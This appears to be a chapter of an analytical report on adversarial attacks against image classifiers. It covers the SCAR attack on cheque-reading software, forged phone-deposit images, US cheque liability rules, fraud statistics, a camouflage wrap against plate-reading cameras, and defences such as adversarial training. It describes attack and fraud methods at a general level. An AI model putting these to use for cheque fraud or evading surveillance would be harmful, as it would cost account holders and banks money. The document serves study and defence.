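The team licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply major US banks and ran the attack on 111 cheques. The attack succeeded on 19 (17.1%), meaning both readers gave the same wrong amount. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar cheques could be from about 11% to 25%.

For the cheque for 401 dollars, both readers answered 701 with at least 80% confidence, and Balkanski and colleagues give the combined figure in the patent application as 0.909. Other cheques went from 562 dollars to 862, from 72 to 92 and from 2 to 3. The changes are hard to see. The images were 1,000 pixels wide, and the attack altered about 27 pixels in each:

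| | Courtesy amount | Legal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pixels flipped | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| Average number of queries | 1,615 | 8,757 |

These averages cover only the successes that the team classed as high-confidence, in which each reader assigned the wrong amount a probability of at least 50%. Failed attempts may have used more queries. The legal amount took more than five times as many queries as the courtesy amount, presumably because a line of handwriting has many more border pixels to try.

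The paper reports that 76.5% of the successful attacks were high-confidence cases. That cannot be right if there were 19 successes, because 14 out of 19 is 73.7% and 15 out of 19 is 78.9%. The figure would fit 13 out of 17, so perhaps the team left two cheques out of that count, but the paper does not explain it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main result.

More importantly, the success rate counts every wrong amount, including lower ones that are no use to a thief, such as a cheque for 701 dollars read as 401. All four examples are increases, but the paper does not report how many of the 19 were.

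SCAR fooled the single reader of Uruguayan amounts nearly every time, but it fooled the commercial software, which compares the results of two readers, 17.1% of the time. That comparison probably explains much of the difference, as Balkanski and colleagues suggest. But the commercial software also used different models, and the team did not report how often each of the two commercial readers failed on its own, so we don't know how much the comparison helped.

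### Could a black and white reader be much harder to fool?

Balkanski and colleagues set their results against a theorem about how robust such a classifier can be. For images with *d* pixels and *m* labels, they prove that a simple linear classifier exists for which every label has at least one image that keeps its label after any

$$\frac{d}{4}-\frac{\sqrt{2d\ln m}}{2}$$

pixel flips. With 784 pixels and ten labels, this is 196 − 30 = 166 flips. In practice, 7 flips were enough for most digits.

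The proof assigns each label a random pattern of black and white pixels, then gives every image the label whose pattern it matches in the most pixels. Two random patterns of 784 pixels differ in about 392 of them, and it is possible to choose ten patterns so that every pair differs in more than 332. To make one pattern match another as closely as it matches itself, an attacker has to flip half of the pixels in which the two differ, which is at least 166.

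Comparing 166 with 7 is unfair to the digit readers. The guarantee covers only one image per label, a random pattern that looks like television static, and the classifier in the proof can't read handwriting at all. A handwritten digit in these images has only about 100 ink pixels, so 166 flips could erase it completely, and no reader that agrees with people could still identify the original digit after that.

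A second theorem in the same paper covers typical images instead of the best ones, and its guarantee is much weaker. For two labels, there is a classifier that withstands at least √*d*/8 flips on average over random images, or 3.5 flips for 784 pixels. This classifier just checks whether more than half of the pixels are black, and a random image is actually about 11 flips away from a tie, which is not far from 7. The theorems show that the black and white format does not in itself make every image easy to misread, but they give little indication of how robust a good digit reader could be.

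### What the test left out

The software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed reported both readers' confidence scores after every query. SCAR needs these scores to choose a pixel, but a bank's customer would not normally see them. The attack also needed about 10,400 queries per cheque, and the team says that each one was expensive. Someone who obtained the same software could run the search in private, as the researchers did, but a bank might use another version or require much more than 50% confidence before it accepts a reading.

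The team also gave the images to the software as files. They did not print an altered cheque, photograph one with a phone or put one into a cash machine. They argue that an attacker could bypass the camera, but they did not demonstrate this with a bank's app.

Printing could well defeat the attack. On a cheque six inches (15 cm) wide, one pixel of a 1,000-pixel image covers about 0.15 millimetres. If the camera's grid is half a pixel out of line with a printed dot, the dot falls partly on two neighbouring pixels and makes both grey. Binarisation may then turn both black, both white or one of each. SCAR does not account for this, and the alteration depends on a few dozen such dots.

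SCAR therefore answers one of Graese and colleagues' two arguments, by showing that binarisation does not protect cheque-reading software against changes that are already black and white. It does not address their argument about scanning, because nothing was scanned. The two studies agree about the case that matters most for phone deposits, in which attackers submit their own images, since Graese and colleagues had explicitly excluded such attackers.

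Balkanski and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the problem. Their patent application, which proposes a filter to detect suspicious series of queries, belongs to Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection for AI systems. Cisco acquired the company in October 2024. A test by a bank or an independent laboratory would be welcome, though the commercial interest is no reason to doubt the 19 misread cheques.

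Someone who fools cheque software could also blame the software for the error, since anyone who looks at the cheque sees the true amount. Menet, Gagnon and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Spartan Networks*, which uses cheque fraud as its running example of an attack on a neural network. The visible amount makes the error easy to prove afterwards, though this doesn't settle who bears the loss. The paper's experiments used only single handwritten digits.

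### Later attacks, and the role of generative models

Later work has added new methods, but there is no known second test on commercial cheque software. *FAWA* disguises the alteration as a watermark, so that a person reading the document has an innocent explanation for the marks. It attacks neural networks that read whole lines of text, and reports that they produced the attacker's chosen text every time. Binarisation is meant to remove pale backgrounds such as watermarks, so the method may suit invoices and contracts better than cheques.

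In *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, Bayram and Barner (2022) also attacked black and white images, and named reading bank cheques and number plates among the uses at risk. They designed their attack to be simple and efficient, and tested it on two image collections and three networks.

None of these attacks used a generative model. A brief search in late 2026 found no case of one producing a cheque that people read correctly and software misreads. In the nearest experiment, by Song, Kushman and colleagues, a GAN drew digits that a classifier misread, though most people read them correctly. Extending this to cheques would mean producing matching figures and words that two separate software readers misread as the same wrong amount.

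A more obvious criminal use of image generators is to forge the cheque itself. OrboGraph's *How Fraudsters Use Gen AI to Alter Checks in Seconds* warns that one prompt can produce dozens or even hundreds of cheques. OrboGraph sells cheque-processing software, so it has an interest in the warning. Secureframe's *What a Fake Check Taught Us About AI-Enabled Banking Fraud* describes an attempted fraud against the company and presents it as part of a new wave of AI-assisted crime.

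Forged images of cheques are older than these tools. *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems* (2014) presented a way to defraud online banking with them, and attributed the vulnerability to the banks' reliance on digital images and on devices they do not control. The software reads the false amount in a forged image correctly, so more accurate reading would not catch the forgery. Comparing the two amounts would not catch it either, because the forger can write the same false amount in both places.

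## From a misread or forged cheque to stolen money

A forgery deceives the bank about whether a cheque is genuine, while an adversarial example makes the bank's software misread the amount on a cheque that may be genuine. Anyone who looks at a misread cheque can see the mistake, but a good forgery looks right to both people and software. The two frauds are therefore discovered in different ways, and different US rules decide which bank pays for them.

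### Where the $300 comes from

Suppose Alice writes Bob a cheque for $401. Bob alters the image of the cheque as Balkanski and colleagues did, and his bank's software reads $701. His bank credits him $701 and sends the image and the amount to Alice's bank, which pays $701 and takes it out of Alice's account. Bob has gained $300 at Alice's expense, and so far neither bank has lost anything.

Bob probably also has to lie about the amount. Gjomemo, Malik and colleagues studied three banking apps for *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems*, and each app required the customer to type in the amount. When the team typed an amount that differed from the one on the cheque, the bank's server detected the difference and prompted them to enter it again. They repeated the wrong amount and the server accepted it at first, but the bank later credited the amount on the cheque.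 The team took this as a sign that a person steps in when the typed amount and the software's reading disagree.

If Bob types $401, the mismatch may lead to a review by someone who can see that he is right. If he types $701, his entry matches the software's reading and nobody has a reason to check. But he has entered a false amount while logged in to his own account, so he can hardly blame the software.

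Alice's bank also receives the image and may catch the error if it reads the amount again with different software, because Bob designed the alteration for his own bank's reader. Some businesses use positive pay, a service in which they send their bank a daily record of the cheques they have issued. A bank that compares $701 with a record of $401 can stop the payment however convincing the image is. Gjomemo and colleagues cite a survey of 5,700 companies in which 23% did not use positive pay because of the cost, and only companies used it.

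Otherwise Alice has to compare her bank statement with her own records, which many account holders apparently never do. If she does, she can easily make her case, because the image on file shows $401 in both figures and words.

### Words over figures

Most US law on cheques comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state enacts in its own version. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114*, "words prevail over numbers" when a cheque's terms conflict. The United Kingdom has had the same rule since 1882 under section 9 of its Bills of Exchange Act, so if the two amounts differ, the bank owes the amount in words.

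Courts can apply the rule strictly. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* describes a dispute over a loan document in which the court held that the borrowers owed $1,007,000 because that was the amount in words, and refused to consider outside evidence about the loan. The rule can only help if the cheque gives the amount in words, and Burnett points out in *UCC Check Presentment* that a US cheque does not have to give it in both words and digits.

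If an attack fools only the software that reads the figures, the rule still determines the cheque's amount. A Uruguayan cheque for 1625 that a model misread as 15625 is still a cheque for 1625. The rule isn't needed for Alice's cheque, which is for $401 in both places.

The law on altered cheques also doesn't clearly cover Bob's change of a few pixels. Section 64 of the *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, treats a change to the sum payable as a material alteration, which generally makes the cheque void except against whoever made the change. Unlike a thief who turns $401 into $701 with a pen, Bob has only roughened the edges of some pen strokes, and the cheque is still an order to pay $401.

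### Which bank bears the loss

Alice's bank has paid $300 too much and can claim it from Bob's bank. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-209*, whoever encodes a cheque (adds the amount to its machine-readable data) guarantees to the later banks that the amount is correct. If it is wrong, the encoder owes them the resulting loss, plus expenses and lost interest. If a customer encodes the cheque, the customer's bank gives the same guarantee.

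Alice also has a guarantee under Regulation CC, a federal rule set out in full in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank that passes on a cheque image for payment guarantees that the image accurately shows the front and back of the original, and that the data sent with it includes the correct amount. It owes this guarantee to the later banks and to the person who wrote the cheque. Bob's image arguably meets the first condition, since it shows $401 just as the paper does, but the data sent with it doesn't include the correct amount.

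Regulation CC also covers frauds in which the software reads everything correctly. The table compares four ways to abuse a $401 cheque or its image.

| Fraud | Paper cheque | Image shows | Bank records | What makes the bank that accepted the image liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread image | $401 | $401 | $701 | Guarantee that the recorded amount is correct |
| Altered image | $401 | $701 | $701 | Guarantee that the image matches the paper |
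| Invented image | None | $701 | $701 | Duty to cover losses from images not derived from paper |
| Duplicate deposit | $401, paid in again elsewhere | $401 | $401 | Duty to cover the loss of the bank that took the paper |

In each case, the bank that accepted the image bears the loss unless it can recover the money from its customer. That seems sensible, since this bank chose the software and knows who made the deposit. For a duplicate deposit, however, the second bank cannot claim if the paper cheque carried an endorsement that should have warned it, such as "for mobile deposit only". In the last two rows, a bank that was itself negligent recovers less.

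None of the four rules covers a cheque that a thief altered on paper before photographing it, because the image then matches the paper. Other rules cover those cheques.

The law on encoding grew out of ordinary mistakes. Burnett's *Encoding Error Proves Costly* describes a $240,000 cheque from April 2000 that a bank encoded wrongly, at considerable cost to itself. Banks can correct many such errors through the Federal Reserve without going to court. The Alabama Supreme Court, in a case reproduced by FindLaw, called this a shorthand procedure that does not remove the right to claim under the encoding guarantee. The bank in that case had encoded too small an amount, but the wording of the guarantee also covers amounts that are too large.

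### How long Bob has

Regulation CC limits how long a bank can delay access to deposited money. If Bob deposits a local cheque on Monday, his bank must normally let him spend the money by Wednesday. It may hold back cash withdrawals above $825 for one more day, but Bob's $701 is below that.

The bank can wait longer in some cases, including for the part of a day's deposits above $6,725 or when it has good reason to doubt that the other bank will pay. The usual extension is up to five business days. The normal deadline for ordinary cheques does not apply to accounts less than 30 days old. Banks may also be free to hold phone deposits for longer, because Regulation CC treats electronic images as cheques in its rules on collecting and returning them, but its rules on access to the money are in a separate part.

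These delays work best against cheques that bounce. If Alice's bank received a forged cheque on Tuesday and refused it, the refusal should reach Bob's bank by 2 p.m. on Thursday. Bob could already have emptied the account on Wednesday if the hold lasted two days, but with a longer hold his bank could take the credit back.

A misread cheque does not bounce, because Alice signed it, her account has the money, and her bank has no obvious reason to refuse it. The hold would end without incident, and the error might go unnoticed until Alice read her statement.

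Even then, she may still be able to get the money back. BankersOnline's *Time Limitation on Correcting Encoding Errors* (2013) gives a limit of six months for corrections through the Federal Reserve and three years for claims under the encoding guarantee. Under Regulation CC, someone who discovers a breach should report it within 30 days, or they may be unable to recover losses caused by the delay. If Bob no longer has the $300 by then, his bank may have to pay it.

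Many banks also limit how much a customer can deposit by phone. Such a limit hardly affects a single gain of $300, but it makes the trick harder to repeat often enough to be worthwhile.

### Three forged images that cleared

In a 2014 paper, Gjomemo and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago and the University of Michigan-Dearborn described testing digital forgery on real banks. They altered the amounts on images of three small cheques, using figures and words already on the cheque so the handwriting matched. They then modified an Android phone to pass these images to the banking apps in place of the camera's pictures. All three banks accepted the forgeries, and the cheques cleared within a business day.

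To avoid stealing anything, Gjomemo and colleagues used accounts owned by the same person at both ends, so each false gain was also that person's loss. They told the banks about five months before submitting the paper, and the banks acknowledged the problem. Three cheques are too few to estimate a success rate, and the team did not test cheques with large amounts or altered account numbers, or cheques invented from nothing. Since small deposits may attract little scrutiny, the test does not show that a forged cheque for $20,000 would have cleared.

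Balkanski and colleagues never tried to bypass the camera in a bank's app, but Gjomemo's team had done it years earlier with forged images. A SCAR image may not have got through, because two of the three apps sent the bank a much smaller file than the phone had supplied, in one case 80 kilobytes instead of 700. Compression could easily blur the few pixels that SCAR changes, whereas a forged "7" only has to remain legible.

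With a paper deposit, a bank clerk could feel the cheque and look for chemical stains or a missing watermark, and the bank kept the paper as evidence. With a phone deposit, the bank sees only a picture, and the possible cheat keeps the original. In the team's tests, a cheque with the payee's name misspelled also went through, which suggests that the software did not read handwritten names at all.

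### What cheque thieves do

In the United States, much cheque fraud starts with stolen post. *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, covers reports that financial institutions filed between 27 February and 31 August 2023. Thieves had taken cheques from letterboxes and collection boxes, and some had robbed postal workers. In one case, prosecutors charged a postal employee with stealing more than $1.6 million in cheques and paying them into his own account.

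A manual review of the reports found three main ways of using a stolen cheque. Thieves altered the cheque in about 44% of cases, used it as a model for counterfeits in 26%, and simply signed it and paid it in in 20%. Some altered cheques by crossing out the name or using correction fluid. Others "washed" them, removing the ink with chemicals and writing in new details.

Thieves changed the payee's name more often than the amount. This makes adversarial examples harder to profit from, because SCAR changes only how software reads the amount. Bob needs a cheque that Alice has already made out to him, so she knows whom to accuse. A thief who uses solvent to remove the ink from a stolen cheque can choose both the name and the amount.

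The thieves in FinCEN's reports tended to avoid bank staff by using cash machines and phone deposits. Some opened accounts online in the payee's name or a very similar name, often with stolen identity documents, or recruited other people to receive the money. These methods get around the checks on who is depositing and don't require fooling the software that reads the amount.

More recent cases also depend on people and accounts. A Florida ring trained its recruits to avoid setting off bank alerts, according to Pape (2026) in *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on*. A federal indictment alleges that another ring took $7 million from nine banks and credit unions, and it quotes the text messages that helped get deposits past their fraud controls, according to Pape (2026) in *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions*.

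A thief who gained $300 from each misread cheque would need more than 23,000 of them to steal $7 million. At SCAR's success rate of 17.1%, the thief would have to alter about 136,000 genuine cheques, or more if some misreadings lowered the amount.

### What the official figures count

Published figures for cheque fraud differ enormously because they count different things. FinCEN's total of $688 million covers 15,417 reports of suspected cheque fraud involving stolen post. It includes failed attempts and may count some transactions twice. The median report was for $14,215, almost fifty times Bob's gain.

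Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 400 risk professionals in the last quarter of 2025, lists cheques and debit cards as the hardest hit by fraud. In an earlier Federal Reserve survey, cheques accounted for 30% of institutions' fraud losses in 2024 and debit cards for 39%, according to Barbour.

Losses from cheque fraud can be much smaller than the amounts attempted. An older American Bankers Association survey of 151 institutions estimated that there was $15.1 billion in attempted cheque fraud in 2018 and that banks stopped 91% of it, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Actual losses were $1.3 billion, according to Banking Exchange's *Check Fraud on the Rise Despite Anti-Scam Efforts, ABA Says*.

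Cheque fraud is a much smaller problem in Britain. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, puts losses at £4.1 million for 2025, the lowest figure the group has reported. Fraud in which criminals trick people into making a bank transfer cost £576.4 million in the same year.

| Source | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | February to August 2023 | $688 million | Suspected fraud with stolen post, including attempts |
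| Federal Reserve Financial Services | Late 2025 | Cheques and debit cards hardest hit | Survey answers, not a total of losses |
| ABA Banking Journal | 2018 | $15.1 billion | Attempted cheque fraud, estimated from a survey |
| Banking Exchange | 2018 | $1.3 billion | Actual losses, from the same survey |
| UK Finance | 2025 | £4.1 million, 795 cases | Losses and cases that its members reported |

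FedPayments Improvement's *Today's Payments Fraud Landscape*, on a Federal Reserve website, cites an outside estimate that US institutions lost $33.6 billion to cheque fraud in 2025, about 26 times the bankers' figure for 2018. Cheque fraud has grown, but a gap that large probably also reflects a different way of counting.

Cheque fraud in the United States has more than doubled since 2020, even though the number of cheques the Federal Reserve processes each year has fallen by 82% in three decades, according to the Richmond Fed's *Fighting Payments Fraud* (2025). In Britain, banks reported stopping £107.4 million of attempted cheque fraud in 2025, 96% of the total.

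### Cheques made with generative AI

A forger could use an image generator to make a convincing cheque without a real one to copy. Warnings from vendors such as OrboGraph make it seem much easier to establish how often this happens than it is. The attempted fraud against Secureframe was a real incident, but one case is little evidence of how widespread the problem is.

Cifas, the non-profit organisation that runs Britain's National Fraud Database, has given a broader warning that covers documents of every kind. Its report on the first half of 2026 mentions "growing concerns" about AI-enabled impersonation and digitally manipulated documents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). But filings for false identities, where one might expect generated documents to turn up, fell by 35% over the same period.

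Official statistics don't show how many counterfeit cheques are made with image generators. FinCEN and UK Finance sort cheque fraud by what the criminal did, such as altering a cheque or forging a signature, and don't separate counterfeits made with an image generator from those made with ordinary software. Under US rules, a bank that passes on an image of a cheque that never existed on paper has to cover the losses of later banks, whichever program made the image.

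Generative AI may also help forgers less than it seems, because convincing cheques were already easy to make. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the Richmond Fed that anyone can recreate a cheque with blank cheque paper from Amazon or Staples. A forger still needs the details of an account with money in it, and another account from which to withdraw the proceeds.

Thefts by adversarial example would be even harder to find in these figures. UK Finance counts a cheque as altered only if a criminal has changed something on a genuine one, such as the name or the amount. Bob has changed neither in any way a person could read. Unless someone examined the pixels, Alice's bank would probably treat the $300 as an encoding error and correct it without recording a fraud.

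## Attacks outside the laboratory and the cheaper alternatives

On 7 August 2026, a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a chaotic computer-generated pattern drove past a roadside camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Bill Swearingen, the security researcher behind the pattern, says the camera's software did not recognise the Yaris as a car. Unlike the academics who tested altered signs and cheques, he wants the public to use his patterns to "opt out of being tracked".

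The camera came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars for the police. They also record a car's make, model and colour, so the police can trace where it has been. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use the company's technology, according to company figures in NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026).

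### The wrapped Toyota

Swearingen spent about a year on the project, which he calls noRecognition. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) explains that he first tried to defeat open-source detectors one at a time. He later trained a reinforcement learning model to design the patterns. The model makes a pattern and runs detection software on an object covered with it. If the software still finds the object, the model adjusts the pattern and tries again. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

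This doesn't show that the patterns can fool Flock's cameras and Axon's police body cameras, although Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* concludes that it does. A company can retrain an open-source detector on its own pictures and combine it with other software, so using the pattern on a Flock camera is in effect a transfer attack. Attacks that hide road signs had transferred badly to production cars. Jalopnik also notes that Swearingen has published little about how the patterns work.

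A video by Donut Media, the YouTube channel that helped him wrap the Yaris, suggests that the camera was hard to fool. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says it does not save a photo if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

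Covering the windows also removes one of the features that make a car recognisable. A Yaris fully wrapped in plain grey vinyl would have shown how much of the effect came from the pattern, but Carscoops mentions no such comparison.

Several other points remain unverified. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, which came out before the video, called the Def Con demonstration a single test. It is unclear whether the windows were covered that day or whether the video shows the same run. The accounts omit the number of passes, the camera model and the software version, and they differ on whether the camera keeps a picture of a car it fails to classify. If it does, a person looking through the stored footage could still read the number plate, because the pattern covers the bodywork and not the plate (Cluley, 2026, *An "invisible" car?*).

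Neither Carscoops article quotes a response from Flock to the wrap. That month, the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that people who damage the cameras may not realise they are committing a felony.

Swearingen also has a financial interest in patterned clothing. His crowdfunding campaign for it had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The day before the Def Con test, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that he saw no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing. He added that a new version of the recognition software could defeat even a garment that had passed.

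Even a wrap that usually worked would be a poor way to avoid being tracked, because a driver passes many cameras. If the wrap defeated each camera 90% of the time, independently, the car would have about a 12% chance of passing 20 cameras undetected. Any camera that did detect the car would record a very unusual vehicle, much easier to pick out than an ordinary grey Yaris. Schneier (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* that Flock lets police search for cars by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks, a feature the company calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint".

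### Cones, eggs and a roof rake

In Denver that autumn, a man stopped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis without any computing. Tangermann (2026) describes the method in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, based on local newspaper reports. The man pulls his car in front of a taxi, which stops, and then puts traffic cones around it. The taxi stays where it is because its software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter.

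The man egged Waymo cars seven times in October, and a company representative put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office did not press charges because it found no damage and so did not believe he had committed a crime, but officials were still gathering evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. His motive is unknown. His car is registered to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo, but that is weak evidence of a motive.

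The software correctly identifies the cones, so neither more accurate recognition nor any defence designed to catch adversarial examples would help. A car that ignored cones would endanger road workers.

Opponents of Flock's cameras have also mostly used simple tools. NPR's review of local news found vandalism in at least 36 states, where people had sawn cameras down, painted over them, shot at them or driven into them. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stands at an intersection a few times a week and blocks a camera's view with a sign taped to a roof rake. Others went to their city councils, which can stop more surveillance than a pattern on a car could. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, told NPR that at least 100 cities had switched them off or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

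Simple methods don't always work either. Chemello (2026) reported in *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* that Flock's cameras can record number plates in infrared through a rubbish bag.

### Why a real attacker might not bother

Gilmer and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour in 2018, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They noted that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or cover it. Either method works on every make of car, at any distance and in any light, and requires no knowledge of the car's software.

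Storms knock road signs down and branches cover them, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it. If it does this well, for example by using a map, it is already protected against many attacks that stop it from detecting a sign. Resisting stickers does not make a car safe if it can't cope with missing signs.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would need a picture that people can't tell from the original, and found no convincing one. Attackers usually have more freedom. One of their examples was drivers who coat their number plates with a clear spray to spoil photographs. People evidently try cheap methods like this without much proof that they work. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* quotes a warning that a camera's infrared flash may be too weak to obscure the characters on a treated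 plate.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined what attackers do in practice. One case study concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages had caused trouble for a commercial detector that judges them partly by their appearance. Their makers had blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, which anyone can do in an image editor. These criminals had money at stake and sometimes fooled the detector without needing an optimised pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider the attacker's costs when choosing which attacks to study.

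This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it comes from online fraud. A phisher can try a hundred blurred logos in an afternoon at almost no cost and keep the ones that get through. Someone altering road signs has to stand at the roadside for every attempt, so blind guessing takes more effort and preparation on a computer is more worthwhile. Investigators' findings are also biased toward obvious tricks, which are easier to notice than subtle ones.

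Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, raised a different objection in 2016, when Papernot and colleagues had just fooled a sign classifier with altered image files. She told Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* that an attacker who can replace the camera's picture can give the car any picture, so "You can just show it a stop sign." RAND, a US research organisation, adds that an adversary is unlikely to be able to put noise directly into a remote sensor. Purely digital attacks on cars therefore have little practical use, because they require access to the camera feed, which an attacker is unlikely to have and which would make altered images unnecessary.

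Phone deposits are an exception, because customers supply the picture themselves and need no special access. But Bishop's point still applies, since someone who controls the image of a cheque can forge the amount directly, and ordinary cheque fraud costs even less.

Bishop also doubted that the low-resolution cameras in cars could pick up slight distortions painted on a sign. In later work, some printed signs fooled production cars, which partly answers that objection.

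### When an adversarial image would be worth the trouble

An attacker might still prefer to alter a stop sign because people may not notice the change. Road crews can replace a missing sign as soon as someone reports it, and human drivers can see a bag over one. An alteration that only software misreads could stay up for weeks. It could also affect some makes of car without affecting other traffic, which knocking down the sign cannot do.

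No known saboteur has needed adversarial techniques. The man in Denver got out of his car and threw eggs, and O'Rourke waves at passing drivers. Most adversarial signs are also fairly conspicuous. McAfee's simple strip of tape was the alteration that best combined secrecy with an effect on a real car.

People who want to avoid plate readers have a better reason to fool only the software, because a plate that people can't read, such as one covered by mud or a bag, invites attention from the police. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear number-plate sticker that confuses the reading software but lets people read the plate, according to Carscoops. The Blaze describes a project by the researcher Max Harari, who generates a grey pattern for the frame around a plate, meant to stop cameras from detecting the plate while leaving it legible to people. Jordan and Harari were demonstrating a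 weakness, and neither account reports that anyone had used the technique to escape a police search.

Another advantage of a pattern is that it can be reused. Designing one may take millions of tests, but printing another copy costs little. A false sign can affect every vulnerable car that passes, whereas the man with the cones has to trap each taxi separately. Swearingen's clothing business depends on this reuse, since he computes a design once and sells it to many people.

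Once a pattern is on sale, the companies it is meant to defeat can buy a shirt, photograph it and train their software to recognise the person wearing it. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps his best patterns back for this reason, but his customers then get weaker ones. A missing road sign also affects every car that passes, so an attacker does not need an adversarial design to cause trouble on a large scale.

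A false sign can also stand on private land or appear on clothing, so the attacker need not touch public property. In the one documented case, a T-shirt that stopped Waymo taxis in 2024 showed an ordinary, undisguised stop sign. A sign disguised as an advertisement would be more useful to someone who wanted to leave it unattended, because neighbours or the police would probably ask about a real-looking stop sign in a garden beside a main road. Nobody is known to have tried this. The Denver case suggests that avoiding damage can protect an attacker from prosecution, at least for a while, but attackers could already do this with cones.

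Since Gilmer and colleagues made their argument in 2018, generative tools have weakened the assumption that such attacks require an expert. Anyone can now ask an image generator for an odd-looking stop sign. Swearingen says his own model produces new patterns every minute, and a buyer of his clothing would need no technical skill.

Lack of skill may not have been the main obstacle, though. When McAfee published its tape trick in 2020, vulnerable Teslas were on the road and the materials cost almost nothing, yet there is no known crash caused by someone copying it. Making an attack easier matters most to people who already want to attempt it. So far, the clearest demand has come from people who want to stop cameras recognising them, and they still have little proof that the patterns work.

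## Defences and the rules that require them

Adversarial training is one of the oldest defences against adversarial examples. A company uses a simple form of it when it photographs one of Swearingen's patterned shirts and trains its software to recognise the wearer. Other defences clean the picture before the model reads it, prove that a small sticker can't change the reading, or compare the reading with evidence from other sources. According to Vassilev and colleagues, building a model that resists these attacks and stays accurate is still an open problem. The main European rules and the US guidance don't prescribe a test with altered signs.

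### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training makes the loss small on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

As before, *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the weights and *J* the loss. *δ* is a change to the picture no larger than *ε*. For each picture, the program first attacks the current model to find the *δ* that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked picture correctly. It has to keep making new attacks because the weights keep changing.

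In the toy classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction lowered the total by 1.0, enough to turn +0.5 into −0.5. If training leaves only 2,000 pixels with any weight, the same attack lowers the total by 0.2, so a stop sign that still scores +0.5 before the attack keeps its label. But the classifier no longer uses any information from the other 8,000 pixels, which is one way such training can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

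Adversarial training also at least doubles the computation needed to train a model, according to Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) in *Feature Squeezing*. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, the computation grows about elevenfold.

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of change used in training. Training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare a model for a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. Training on a rough imitation of an attack may also help little. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on German traffic signs partly covered by black squares, then attacked them with small computed patches. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy under attack rose from 76.6% to 80.7% for one classifier and fell from 76.1% to 70.0% for the other.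 The squares were not computed to fool the classifiers, so this was not true adversarial training, and the team trained each model only once.

### Cleaning the picture

Xu and colleagues reduced the number of possible colours in a picture or smoothed neighbouring pixels together, then compared the model's output before and after. An ordinary picture should give nearly the same output both times. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the software rejects the picture as a probable attack. Binarisation is the extreme form of colour reduction, with only two possible values per pixel.

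The method caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on two collections of photographs, while rejecting around 5% of genuine pictures. The attacks were static, meaning the attacker had designed them without knowing about the defence. SAC, the filter that blacks out suspicious areas, did less well against DiffSign, which still worked 58% of the time.

Diffusion-based purification uses an image generator to remove an attacker's pattern from a camera picture. The program adds random noise to the picture, which should obscure the pattern, and a diffusion model then removes the noise and restores a plausible picture. The program must add enough noise to hide the pattern without destroying the sign. A DiffSign poster might survive this process because a diffusion model made it, so it already resembles the pictures such models produce.

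Vassilev and colleagues describe a way to combine such a cleaner with randomised smoothing, which can give a guarantee. The software classifies many noisy copies of the picture and outputs the commonest label. If a copy gets the label "stop" with probability at least *p*, the output can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

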